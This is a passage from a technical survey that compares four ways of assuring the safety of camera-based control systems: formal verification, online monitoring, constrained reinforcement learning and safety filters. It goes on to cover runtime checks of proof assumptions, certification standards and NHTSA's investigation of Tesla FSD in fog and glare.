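The four routes offer different kinds of guarantees, so their figures can't be compared directly. Formal verification and conventional safety filters can rule out every failure, but only in a model of the system. Most monitors limit how often one kind of mistake occurs, and constrained training aims to limit an average, which engineers then have to measure. None of the four gives a worst-case guarantee for images from a real camera. Few experiments compare even two routes on the same image-based task, and none seems to compare all four.

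### One form for every claim

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish abstract guarantees, which hold for a model and the data behind it, from operational guarantees, which hold for the real machine in its real surroundings. An abstract guarantee carries over to the real machine if the assumptions linking the two kinds of guarantee are true of that machine. Otherwise, it cannot be relied on for the machine.

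We can compare guarantees by which states and images they cover, how long they hold, and with what probability. The taxiing proof by Katz and colleagues covers every state in a computed set and every image their generator can produce, for unlimited time and without exceptions. It assumes that the generator can produce whatever the camera will record and that the equations of motion are correct. The table describes each route's typical guarantee in the same terms.

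| Route | Claim | Assumptions | What voids it | Cost before deployment | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | No failure from any state in a proved set, for a fixed or unlimited time, for all images from a surrogate model or all errors within a contract | The surrogate model or contract covers what the real camera and network do; the dynamics are correct | Images or errors outside the model; a retrained network | Minutes to thousands of hours of computing for each network | None |
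| Online monitoring | At most a chosen share of successful runs trigger an alarm, or at most a chosen share of unsafe images go undetected | New runs or images are exchangeable with the calibration data | New conditions; a retrained controller | Recorded runs with known outcomes, or labelled images (240,000 for one TaxiNet monitor) | 0.03 milliseconds per step for a small probe, 2.3 seconds for a large vision-language model |
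| Safe reinforcement learning | The average cost per episode stays within a budget in the training conditions, if training succeeds | The cost signal measures the harm; conditions in use match those in training | New scenes; further training | Often millions of simulated steps, or thousands of recorded runs | None |
| Safety filtering | No failure from any state in the safe set, at any time, whatever the controller proposes | Correct dynamics and failure set; a state estimate with a known error bound | A missed obstacle; a larger error; weaker brakes | A barrier function or safety value for each machine and failure set | About 0.4 to 100 milliseconds per action |

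The last row applies to filters with a known dynamics model, including shields in reinforcement learning. Latent safety filters learn their model, and Nakamura and colleagues say the resulting assurance is that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure as its model represents it.

The routes also differ in when work must be repeated, since a retrained network needs a new proof but not a new filter. Mitra and colleagues call the transfer of proofs from one version of a network to the next an open question, which matters because engineers keep retraining networks in practice.

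### Worst cases, probabilities, averages and test results

A worst-case claim covers every state and disturbance in a specified set, however unlikely. A probabilistic claim allows a stated share of exceptions. A claim about an average limits the total harm over many runs but not the harm in any single run. An empirical result describes what happened in a set of tests, such as 35 safe completions in 50 attempts. It supports a claim about future runs only with a confidence interval and an assumption that those runs will resemble the tests.

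Methods within the same route can give different kinds of guarantee. For the single task of aircraft taxiing, Mitra and colleagues list verification methods that give worst-case results, probabilities with confidence intervals, and statistical estimates from simulation.

Oh and colleagues object to average-cost budgets because such budgets permit rare but catastrophic failures. They argue that this conflicts with the purpose of an operational design domain, which is to specify the conditions in which certain failures should never happen.

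For claims that involve chance, Li and colleagues recommend stating two figures:

Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[the guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Ω stands for chance during operation, and at least a share 1 − α of runs must satisfy the guarantee. D stands for chance in collecting the data, which may be unusually favourable. The confidence 1 − δ limits the risk of being misled by such data.

The usual conformal bound gives a single probability that accounts for chance in both the calibration runs and the new run. With 19 independent calibration runs and an accepted risk of 5%, the bound is the largest error in those runs. It covers 95% of new runs on average across possible sets of 19 calibration runs. But the probability that the bound from one particular set covers less than 90% of new runs is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. To be 95% confident that the largest error covers at least 95% of new runs, engineers need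 59 calibration runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

### From one step to a whole run

Suppose a network has a 1% chance of a serious error on each image, and errors are independent. The probability of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.996%

At ten images a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. To keep the risk for the whole run at 1%, the network could err on only about one image in 100,000.

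If the errors cluster in a few runs, as they may under a low sun, the chance that a run contains an error can be far lower than if they were spread evenly across runs. A network that is wrong on every image in one run out of 100, and on none in the others, makes an error in only 1% of runs.

Averages don't convert reliably into probabilities either. As with the budget of 25, the same average can come from brief contact in every episode or long contact in a few. A probability doesn't determine the average either. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a guarantee that at most 1% of episodes include any contact allows an average of zero to ten steps of contact per episode.

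### From all conditions to one condition

A conformal bound is normally marginal, meaning that its probability is an average over all the conditions in the data. Suppose 90% of a car's calibration and test images come from daytime and 10% from night. The error exceeds the bound on 1% of daytime images and 41% of night images. Overall, it exceeds the bound on

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

of images. The 95% bound is therefore correct, but a driver who uses the car only at night gets 59%. The filter on the ordinary world model in the maze study by Mootz and colleagues had the same weakness with hazards due to the block.

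Engineers can calibrate a separate bound for each condition. A 95% bound for night driving alone requires at least 19 night runs. If engineers record runs at random and one in ten is at night, they need about 190 runs in total. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather and five types of road make 60 combinations, which require 1,140 runs even if engineers record exactly 19 in each. These bounds don't cover conditions the engineers didn't list.

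### What testing alone can establish

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p, this must be no more than 5%, which gives

n ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in at most one trial in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials in total. Tests on real robots commonly use ten trials, and at the same confidence level, ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

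A limit of one in a billion requires three billion trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of driving, 1,000 cars would have to drive nonstop for about 340 years. Simulation is faster, but Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that a million runs of their taxiing simulation would take about 70 days. At that rate, three billion would take more than 570 years. Running many computers in parallel could shorten this, but the result would apply only to the simulator's images. The trials must also represent the conditions of use, and retraining the network invalidates the count unless engineers can show that the change doesn't matter.

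Even 1,000 trials may be too few to rank two methods. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested safety filters for racing cars in 1,000 simulated races each. One filter kept the car safe in 98.2% of races (95% confidence interval 97.2 to 98.9%) and another in 98.0% (96.9 to 98.7%). These results don't show which of the two is safer, but they do show that both are much safer than a third filter, which kept the car safe in only 56.8% of races.

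Testing can therefore support modest claims about whole runs, but showing that a failure probability is very small requires additional evidence, such as a proof, and that evidence depends on assumptions of its own.

### Reachable sets from samples

Engineers can also estimate the reachable set by simulating the closed loop from many random starting states and drawing a set around the end points. This works for any network they can run, and the usual guarantee is that a run has at most a small probability of ending outside the estimated set. But the runs that do may end far outside it. For example, if 99.9% of runs end within a metre of the centreline and the rest end at the runway's edge, a set that covers only the first group meets a 0.1% limit but omits every dangerous run.

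Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, asked how many samples a method needs so that no reachable state lies further than a distance r from the estimated set, and no part of the estimated set lies further than r from a reachable state. They considered systems in which the set of starting states has no thin spikes, every part of it has a reasonable chance of being sampled, and the dynamics limit how fast neighbouring states can move apart. They proved that, for small enough r, every method fails with a probability above δ on at least one such system if the number of independent samples is below

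(e^{LT} R/r)ⁿ × ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

Here n is the number of state variables, R is the size of the starting set, T is the time span and L is an upper bound on the rate at which neighbouring states separate.

Suppose r is a tenth of R, LT is 1 and δ is 5%. The formula then gives about 210 samples for two state variables, 7.3 million for six and about 46 trillion for 12. Doubling the time span raises the figure for six variables to 2.9 billion.

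These are worst cases, and a particular system may be much easier, for example if its controller draws neighbouring states together. But the researchers also saw the effect of dimension in simulated robot arms with a fixed controller. According to their fitted curves, halving the error took about 12 times as many random samples with four state variables, 27 times as many with six and 65 times as many with eight. Choosing starting states to search for extremes, instead of at random, reduced these factors to about 7, 13 and 23, but they still grew with the number of variables.

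The theorem covers closed loops with a fixed controller, but not the set of everything a machine could do under any control signal. It means that engineers can't treat a set from a conformal bound as an overapproximation. This is consistent with the bound itself, which guarantees only that a stated share of runs will stay within the set. For a vision-based controller, every feature of the scene that can vary and affects the motion, such as the angle of the sun, would probably count as another variable.

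### The assumptions that papers state

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems (physical machines under software control) to see which assumptions researchers write down. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, each of which could have several labels. Safety was the most common label for guarantees, at 27%.

Of the assumption labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Perception assumptions were less common for safety guarantees than for claims about performance or about whether a workable plan exists. Accurate sensing seems to be an unstated assumption in many papers. Assumptions specific to neural networks were also rare. Many safety guarantees held only for particular starting states.

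We can't tell from the study how often papers on vision-based control omit such assumptions. It covered control, verification and run-time assurance in general, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it probably under-represents work on perception. They also assigned the labels by hand and may have put some assumptions about sensors under the broad label for models. Their recommendation is still useful here. They say a paper should state the limits on noise, delay and missed detections that its guarantee needs, and report how the guarantee changes when those limits do.

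### A filter against training on its corrections

*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering a controller's actions during operation with training the controller on a filter's corrections. The paper's method, FailBank, first lets the controller act alone while a barrier-function filter records how it would have changed each action. It then trains the controller on the corrections that look useful, together with uncorrected actions from successful runs. The trained controller runs without a filter.

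They collected training data on one task, picking up a mango, and tested on ten simulated tasks with fixed obstacles at two levels of difficulty. All methods started from the same states. The table gives averages over the ten tasks. The cost is the total per trial, excluding any already present in the initial scene.

| | π0.5: tasks completed | π0.5: cost | π0: tasks completed | π0: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
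| Original controller | 66.0% | 47.8 | 47.5% | 10.6 |
| With the AEGIS filter | 49.1% | 29.0 | 44.9% | 6.3 |
| Trained with FailBank | 74.5% | 30.8 | 54.4% | 8.1 |

The AEGIS filter reduced the cost most with both models, but it reduced the number of completed tasks. With π0.5, FailBank's cost was nearly as low, and it completed one and a half times as many tasks as AEGIS. In one task, an onion stood among bottles the robot was not supposed to disturb. AEGIS kept pushing the gripper away from the bottles, and so from the onion, until time ran out at step 309. The FailBank controller finished the task at step 189.

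This comparison isn't entirely fair to AEGIS. The filter that supplied FailBank's corrections received the true object positions from the simulator, whereas AEGIS located the obstacles with a vision-language model. FailBank also learned from runs on the benchmark, while AEGIS used no training data from it. The experiment shows that a controller can learn much of what a filter would do, but not that the filter is unnecessary. FailBank has no cost budget and nothing that checks its actions in an unfamiliar scene.

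### A filter against constrained training

*SafeDojo* comes closest to a direct comparison of filtering and safe reinforcement learning from images. All its methods started from the same trained model and faced the same household tasks. The ranking depends on the measure. With obstacles near the target, the AEGIS filter completed the smallest share of tasks without a collision. But it avoided collisions in 88% of the tasks it did complete, compared with 83% for each form of constrained training.

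The results also varied between tasks, which the averages don't show. AEGIS raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from 22.5% to 26.5% in the group that tests spatial relations, but lowered it from 34% to 11% in the long tasks. As in the FailBank study, the researchers ran the competing methods themselves, and the trained controllers had learned with obstacles placed as in this test. AEGIS did better in the tests by Hu and colleagues, which is another reason not to generalise from one comparison.

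The block-lifting test by Nakamura and colleagues added a filter to a controller already trained with a penalty for knocking over the red blocks. It compared the latent safety filter with one from constrained reinforcement learning, which estimates the risk of a future violation and used the same world model and failure classifier. With a strict threshold, the constrained reinforcement learning filter left most runs unfinished. With a looser one, it left only two of 50 runs unfinished, but 14 had a violation, compared with ten for the latent safety filter. The comparison is well controlled, but with 50 runs for each filter, chance could explain part of the differences. The test also doesn't compare a filter with a controller trained to meet a cost budget.

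Oh and colleagues compared filtering with constrained training, but their simulated car received numerical measurements instead of images. CPO, the constrained training method, had the most violations during training in one task and the second most in the other. It also needed far more steps to converge. The predictive filter avoided every violation, but it predicted the consequences of each action using the same simulator that ran the test, which gave it an exact model that a filter with only a camera lacks.

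Constrained training gets harder with images too. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, trained three constrained methods and one unconstrained method on images of 64 by 64 pixels. In five of eight environments, no method learned anything useful. In the other three, all four earned less reward from images than from numerical measurements, and the constrained methods gave up reward without reliably staying within the cost limit. Images therefore weaken both routes, and the results of Oh and colleagues don't show which is weakened more.

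### Where no fair comparison exists

No experiment seems to have compared formal verification or online monitoring with safe reinforcement learning or safety filters on the same image-based task with the same controller. The comparison of *ShieldVLA* with SafeVLA, for instance, is between two ways of training.

Even for aircraft taxiing, where researchers have applied verification, perception contracts, monitoring and fallback control, a higher figure in one study doesn't show that its method is safer. Katz, Păsăreanu, Sinha and their colleagues studied different networks in different conditions, and set the limit at 10, 8 and 6 m from the centreline respectively.

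## How are the routes combined, and what do certification rules ask for?

Engineers can combine the routes by using one to check, during operation, what another assumed before deployment. Safety standards likewise call for both evidence gathered before deployment and supervision of learned components in use. But when the only sensor is a camera, these checks depend on the same images whose faults they are supposed to catch. The US road safety regulator is investigating whether a check of this kind failed in Tesla cars.

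### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A safety proof no longer applies once one of its assumptions fails. Some assumptions are easy to check. In their survey of stated assumptions, Li and colleagues mention a safety proof that allows at most k missing out of any m consecutive measurements, a limit that a simple counter can check. A limit on sensor noise is harder to check because the noise-free value isn't available, so a monitor can only estimate the probability that the assumption holds.

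*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) shows how to turn several such estimates into one estimate of safety. Engineers first divide the possible starting states and model parameters into cells and try to verify each cell. The assumption is that the actual starting state and parameters fall in a cell that passed. Engineers then break this assumption into parts that separate monitors can watch, such as "the machine started in a verified state" and "its motion fits the model". They calibrate each monitor on recorded data, so that when it outputs 0.8, its part of the assumption holds about 80% of the time.

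The last step is to combine the monitors' outputs. If safety requires both assumptions to hold and the outputs are 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest combination is their product, 0.72. If either of two redundant sensors is enough, the result is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.98. Both calculations treat failures as independent. If fog affects both sensors at once, the true probability that at least one works could be as low as 0.9. A shared cause instead makes the product too low, which is the safer kind of error.

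Even with independent failures, a product is less reassuring than it looks. It can't be larger than either factor, so a product of x means only that each monitor's output is at least x. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the probability of both assumptions holding is then at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the monitors' largest calibration errors. A product of 0.9 from perfect monitors guarantees a probability of 81%. If each monitor can be wrong by 5 percentage points, it guarantees 72%.

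The researchers tested the method on Mountain Car and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, with two monitors for each. The table shows how well different combinations predicted safety. The researchers sorted the outputs into ten bins and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of cases that turned out safe to find the largest overestimate. AUROC measures how well the confidence separates safe from unsafe cases.

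| | Largest overestimate, car | Largest overestimate, underwater vehicle | AUROC, car | AUROC, underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 46 points | 32 points | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 44 points | 32 points | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average | 47 points | 42 points | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product | 18 points | 18 points | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | −2 points | 14 points | 0.76 | 0.83 |
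| Bayesian updating | 57 points | 22 points | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The weighted average is a poor choice because high confidence from one monitor can mask an alarm from another. The last two methods learn how to combine the monitors, so they need data recorded from both together, whereas the product lets engineers develop each monitor separately. Squaring the product removed the overestimates for the underwater vehicle but raised the average error from 11 to 24 points. An overestimate of 18 points is still large for a signal used to decide when to switch to a fallback controller.

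Monitoring assumptions also works only if the system tends to fail when the assumptions fail. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the average error of the combined confidence, as an estimate of safety, is at most the sum of three terms: its average error as an estimate of whether the assumptions hold, a bound on how often the system stays safe outside the model, and a bound on how often the model stays safe when an assumption fails. For perception contracts, the last term can be close to 1. In the landing test in *Refining Perception Contracts*, the safe landings averaged about 14 contract violations each, so a monitor that treated every violation as a failure would have raised an alarm on almost all the safe landings.

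### Using a perception contract backwards

That monitor would also have needed the true state, which the camera can only estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) instead uses the contract's preimage, which is the set of all states in which the contract allows a given estimate. If the network satisfies the contract, this set always contains the true state.

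If a contract allows errors of up to 10% of the true distance, an estimate of 30 m could come from any distance between 30/1.1 = 27.3 m and 30/0.9 = 33.3 m. The method picks the riskiest state in this range, here 27.3 m, and passes it to the ordinary controller as if it were the measurement. Unlike a safety filter, it adjusts the estimate and does not override the controller's action.

The paper proves that this keeps the system safe under three conditions. The network must obey the contract, the controller must be safe when it receives the true state, and any action that is safe in one state must also be safe in every state ranked as less risky. Braking fits the third condition well, since a car that can stop within 27 m can also stop within 33 m. Steering doesn't fit it, because a car that may be near either edge of its lane is equally far from the centre in both cases but should steer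 left in only one of them. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk function by trial and don't prove that the function meets the third condition.

They trained a Bayesian neural network rather than inverting a contract mathematically. The network's weights are random, so running it repeatedly on one estimate gives a spread of possible true states. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather.

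In the test, a simulated car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. One network detected the vehicle and another the lane, and a depth camera helped locate both. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them when the controllers used the true state, but only in the nine with clear skies when they used the networks' estimates. In the other 45, which had varying amounts of fog and rain, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction prevented 33 of these 45 failures and caused no new ones. The corrected runs took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception, so the car didn't become safe simply by driving very slowly.

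| Steering method | Failures without correction | Prevented by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified geometric steering | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to the first condition, because in each one the true state fell outside the predicted set at some point. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. But nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same steering method, and none occurred with the simplest one. The steering method therefore seems to matter too, perhaps because some methods tolerate a brief error better or steer the car into states that are harder to perceive. All the results come from one simulator, where the researchers could record the true state for training. Recording it on a real car would require additional sensors.

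### Checking a barrier function just ahead of the machine

Barrier functions are hard to find by hand, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as one. This learned barrier, or neural certificate, guarantees safety only if it meets the barrier condition wherever the condition applies. The computation needed to prove this for the whole state space becomes very large as the number of variables grows, but a machine's actual path covers only a tiny part of that space.

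Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check the barrier during operation, and only for states that the machine could soon reach. At each step, their monitor overapproximates the set of those states from the dynamics and the limits on the control inputs. This doesn't require knowing how the controller works. If this set contains no failure states, the machine carries on. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and a failure state for a point where the barrier is zero, which marks the edge of the supposedly safe set.

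The barrier network uses ReLUs, so it is linear in any region where the same ReLUs are active. The monitor checks the barrier condition in the region around that point by solving linear inequalities. It then repeats the check in neighbouring regions, where one ReLU has switched on or off, until it has covered the part of the safe set's edge that is within reach. If any region fails the check, a fallback takes over.

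The alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work. If the fallback needs h seconds and the monitor receives a new state every ε seconds, the monitor must look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish each check within ε seconds. With a state every 0.1 seconds and a fallback that needs 2 seconds, the monitor has to look 2.2 seconds ahead.

The only test system was a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. The table compares a proof for the whole state space with the monitor's results on 323 runs from random starting states.

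| Barrier network | Proof for all states | Runs with an alarm, 4 s ahead | Runs with an alarm, 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid, after 6 s | 5 | 181 |

For the third network, the monitor found violations that a two-hour attempt at a full proof had not found. Each check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, but the guarantee holds only if every check finishes in time, and checks take longer when the machine is near the edge of the safe set and many regions are within reach. An alarm means only that the barrier is wrong somewhere within reach, so many of the runs with an alarm at 20 seconds might have stayed safe. With a short lookahead, an invalid barrier was good enough for most runs.

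The monitor needs the current state, which the simulation provided. A camera-based system could start the calculation from the whole preimage of an estimate instead of a single state. This would make the reachable set larger, so the monitor would have more regions to check and would raise more alarms.

### What safety standards ask for

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) compares safety filters with the standards that industry uses. The table summarises the paper's account of the documents most relevant to learned components.

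| Document | Scope | What it asks for or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Safety-related electronic systems in general | Formal methods for specification, design and verification, particularly where safety requirements are strictest |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in road vehicles that arise without any fault | Repeatedly searching for such hazards and refining the operational design domain |
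| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Supervision that keeps the AI within set limits, possibly with a backup that doesn't use AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI in safety-related systems | Monitoring and a switch to a backup, with limits that engineers can prove safe |

ISO 21448 matters most for cameras because it covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a network misreading a runway in low sun. The older ISO 26262 covers only faults. Road-vehicle standards and the EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles also call for detecting when a vehicle approaches or leaves its operational design domain. The vehicle must then start a controlled fallback to a state of minimal risk. The monitors and escape plans described earlier perform these tasks.

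All these standards require engineers to show that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level. Hess and colleagues write the risk as a product of four factors:

risk = R × P_E × P_C × P_S

R is how often the system behaves hazardously. P_E is the probability that such behavior leads to a critical event, P_C is the probability that the system can't control the event, and P_S is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. Suppose a controller chooses a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, one in ten of these actions leads to a critical event, half of those events are uncontrollable, and one in five uncontrolled events causes severe harm. The risk is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one case of severe harm in 100,000 hours.

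A safety filter reduces P_C. If it lowers P_C from 50% to 1%, severe harm occurs once in five million hours. Safe reinforcement learning instead reduces R by making the controller choose fewer dangerous actions. If the two effects were independent, using both methods would multiply the benefits. Hess and colleagues argue that an ideal filter brings P_C to zero, but only if engineers know and can measure everything its proof depends on. They concede that in practice a filter can only reduce P_C.

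The analysis relies on the simplifying assumption that the system can measure its state perfectly, and this is a problem for vision-based control. If the controller acts dangerously because the camera has missed an obstacle, a filter that uses the same camera will miss it too, and P_C stays at 50%. The five million hours would apply only to dangerous actions with other causes. A certification argument for a camera-based filter therefore needs separate evidence about perception, such as a perception contract or a second sensor.

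Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing, because one proof can cover a whole class of similar scenarios. Nobody has measured this reduction, and they warn that proving a safe set can take as much work as validating the controller. Engineers still have to define the operational design domain and identify the hazards when they use a filter.

### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), perceives the road only through cameras, and the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view has worsened and warn the driver. This is an online monitor with a person as the fallback. In October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According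 to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must complete this step before it can pursue a recall.

The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA was also looking into six more recent incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash, leaving little time to take over. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in which the warning came too late or not at all. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

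Tesla began work on a software update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla also said that a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns covered both the original and the updated software. NHTSA based these concerns on the available data and had not found that the cars were defective.

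In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for much the same measurements that researchers use to judge a monitor, including the software's alarm threshold and its numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. NHTSA also asked how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility after it appears, how long it then takes to warn the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise at all.

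NHTSA also asked Tesla about the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. It asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes had made real detections less frequent. It also asked why a 2024 update had turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because a warning the driver doesn't notice has the same effect as a missed detection.

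The letter also lists 15 public statements about FSD and asks whether each matches what the system can do. In one of them, Tesla says that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". If Tesla tells drivers that the system works in all weather, they have less reason to expect a handover when visibility drops. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had reached its limits, or that they had to intervene.

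Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due by 12 August 2026. Nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far its cars have driven on FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not in each type of weather, so even a complete answer would not provide that distance. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because Tesla has told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.
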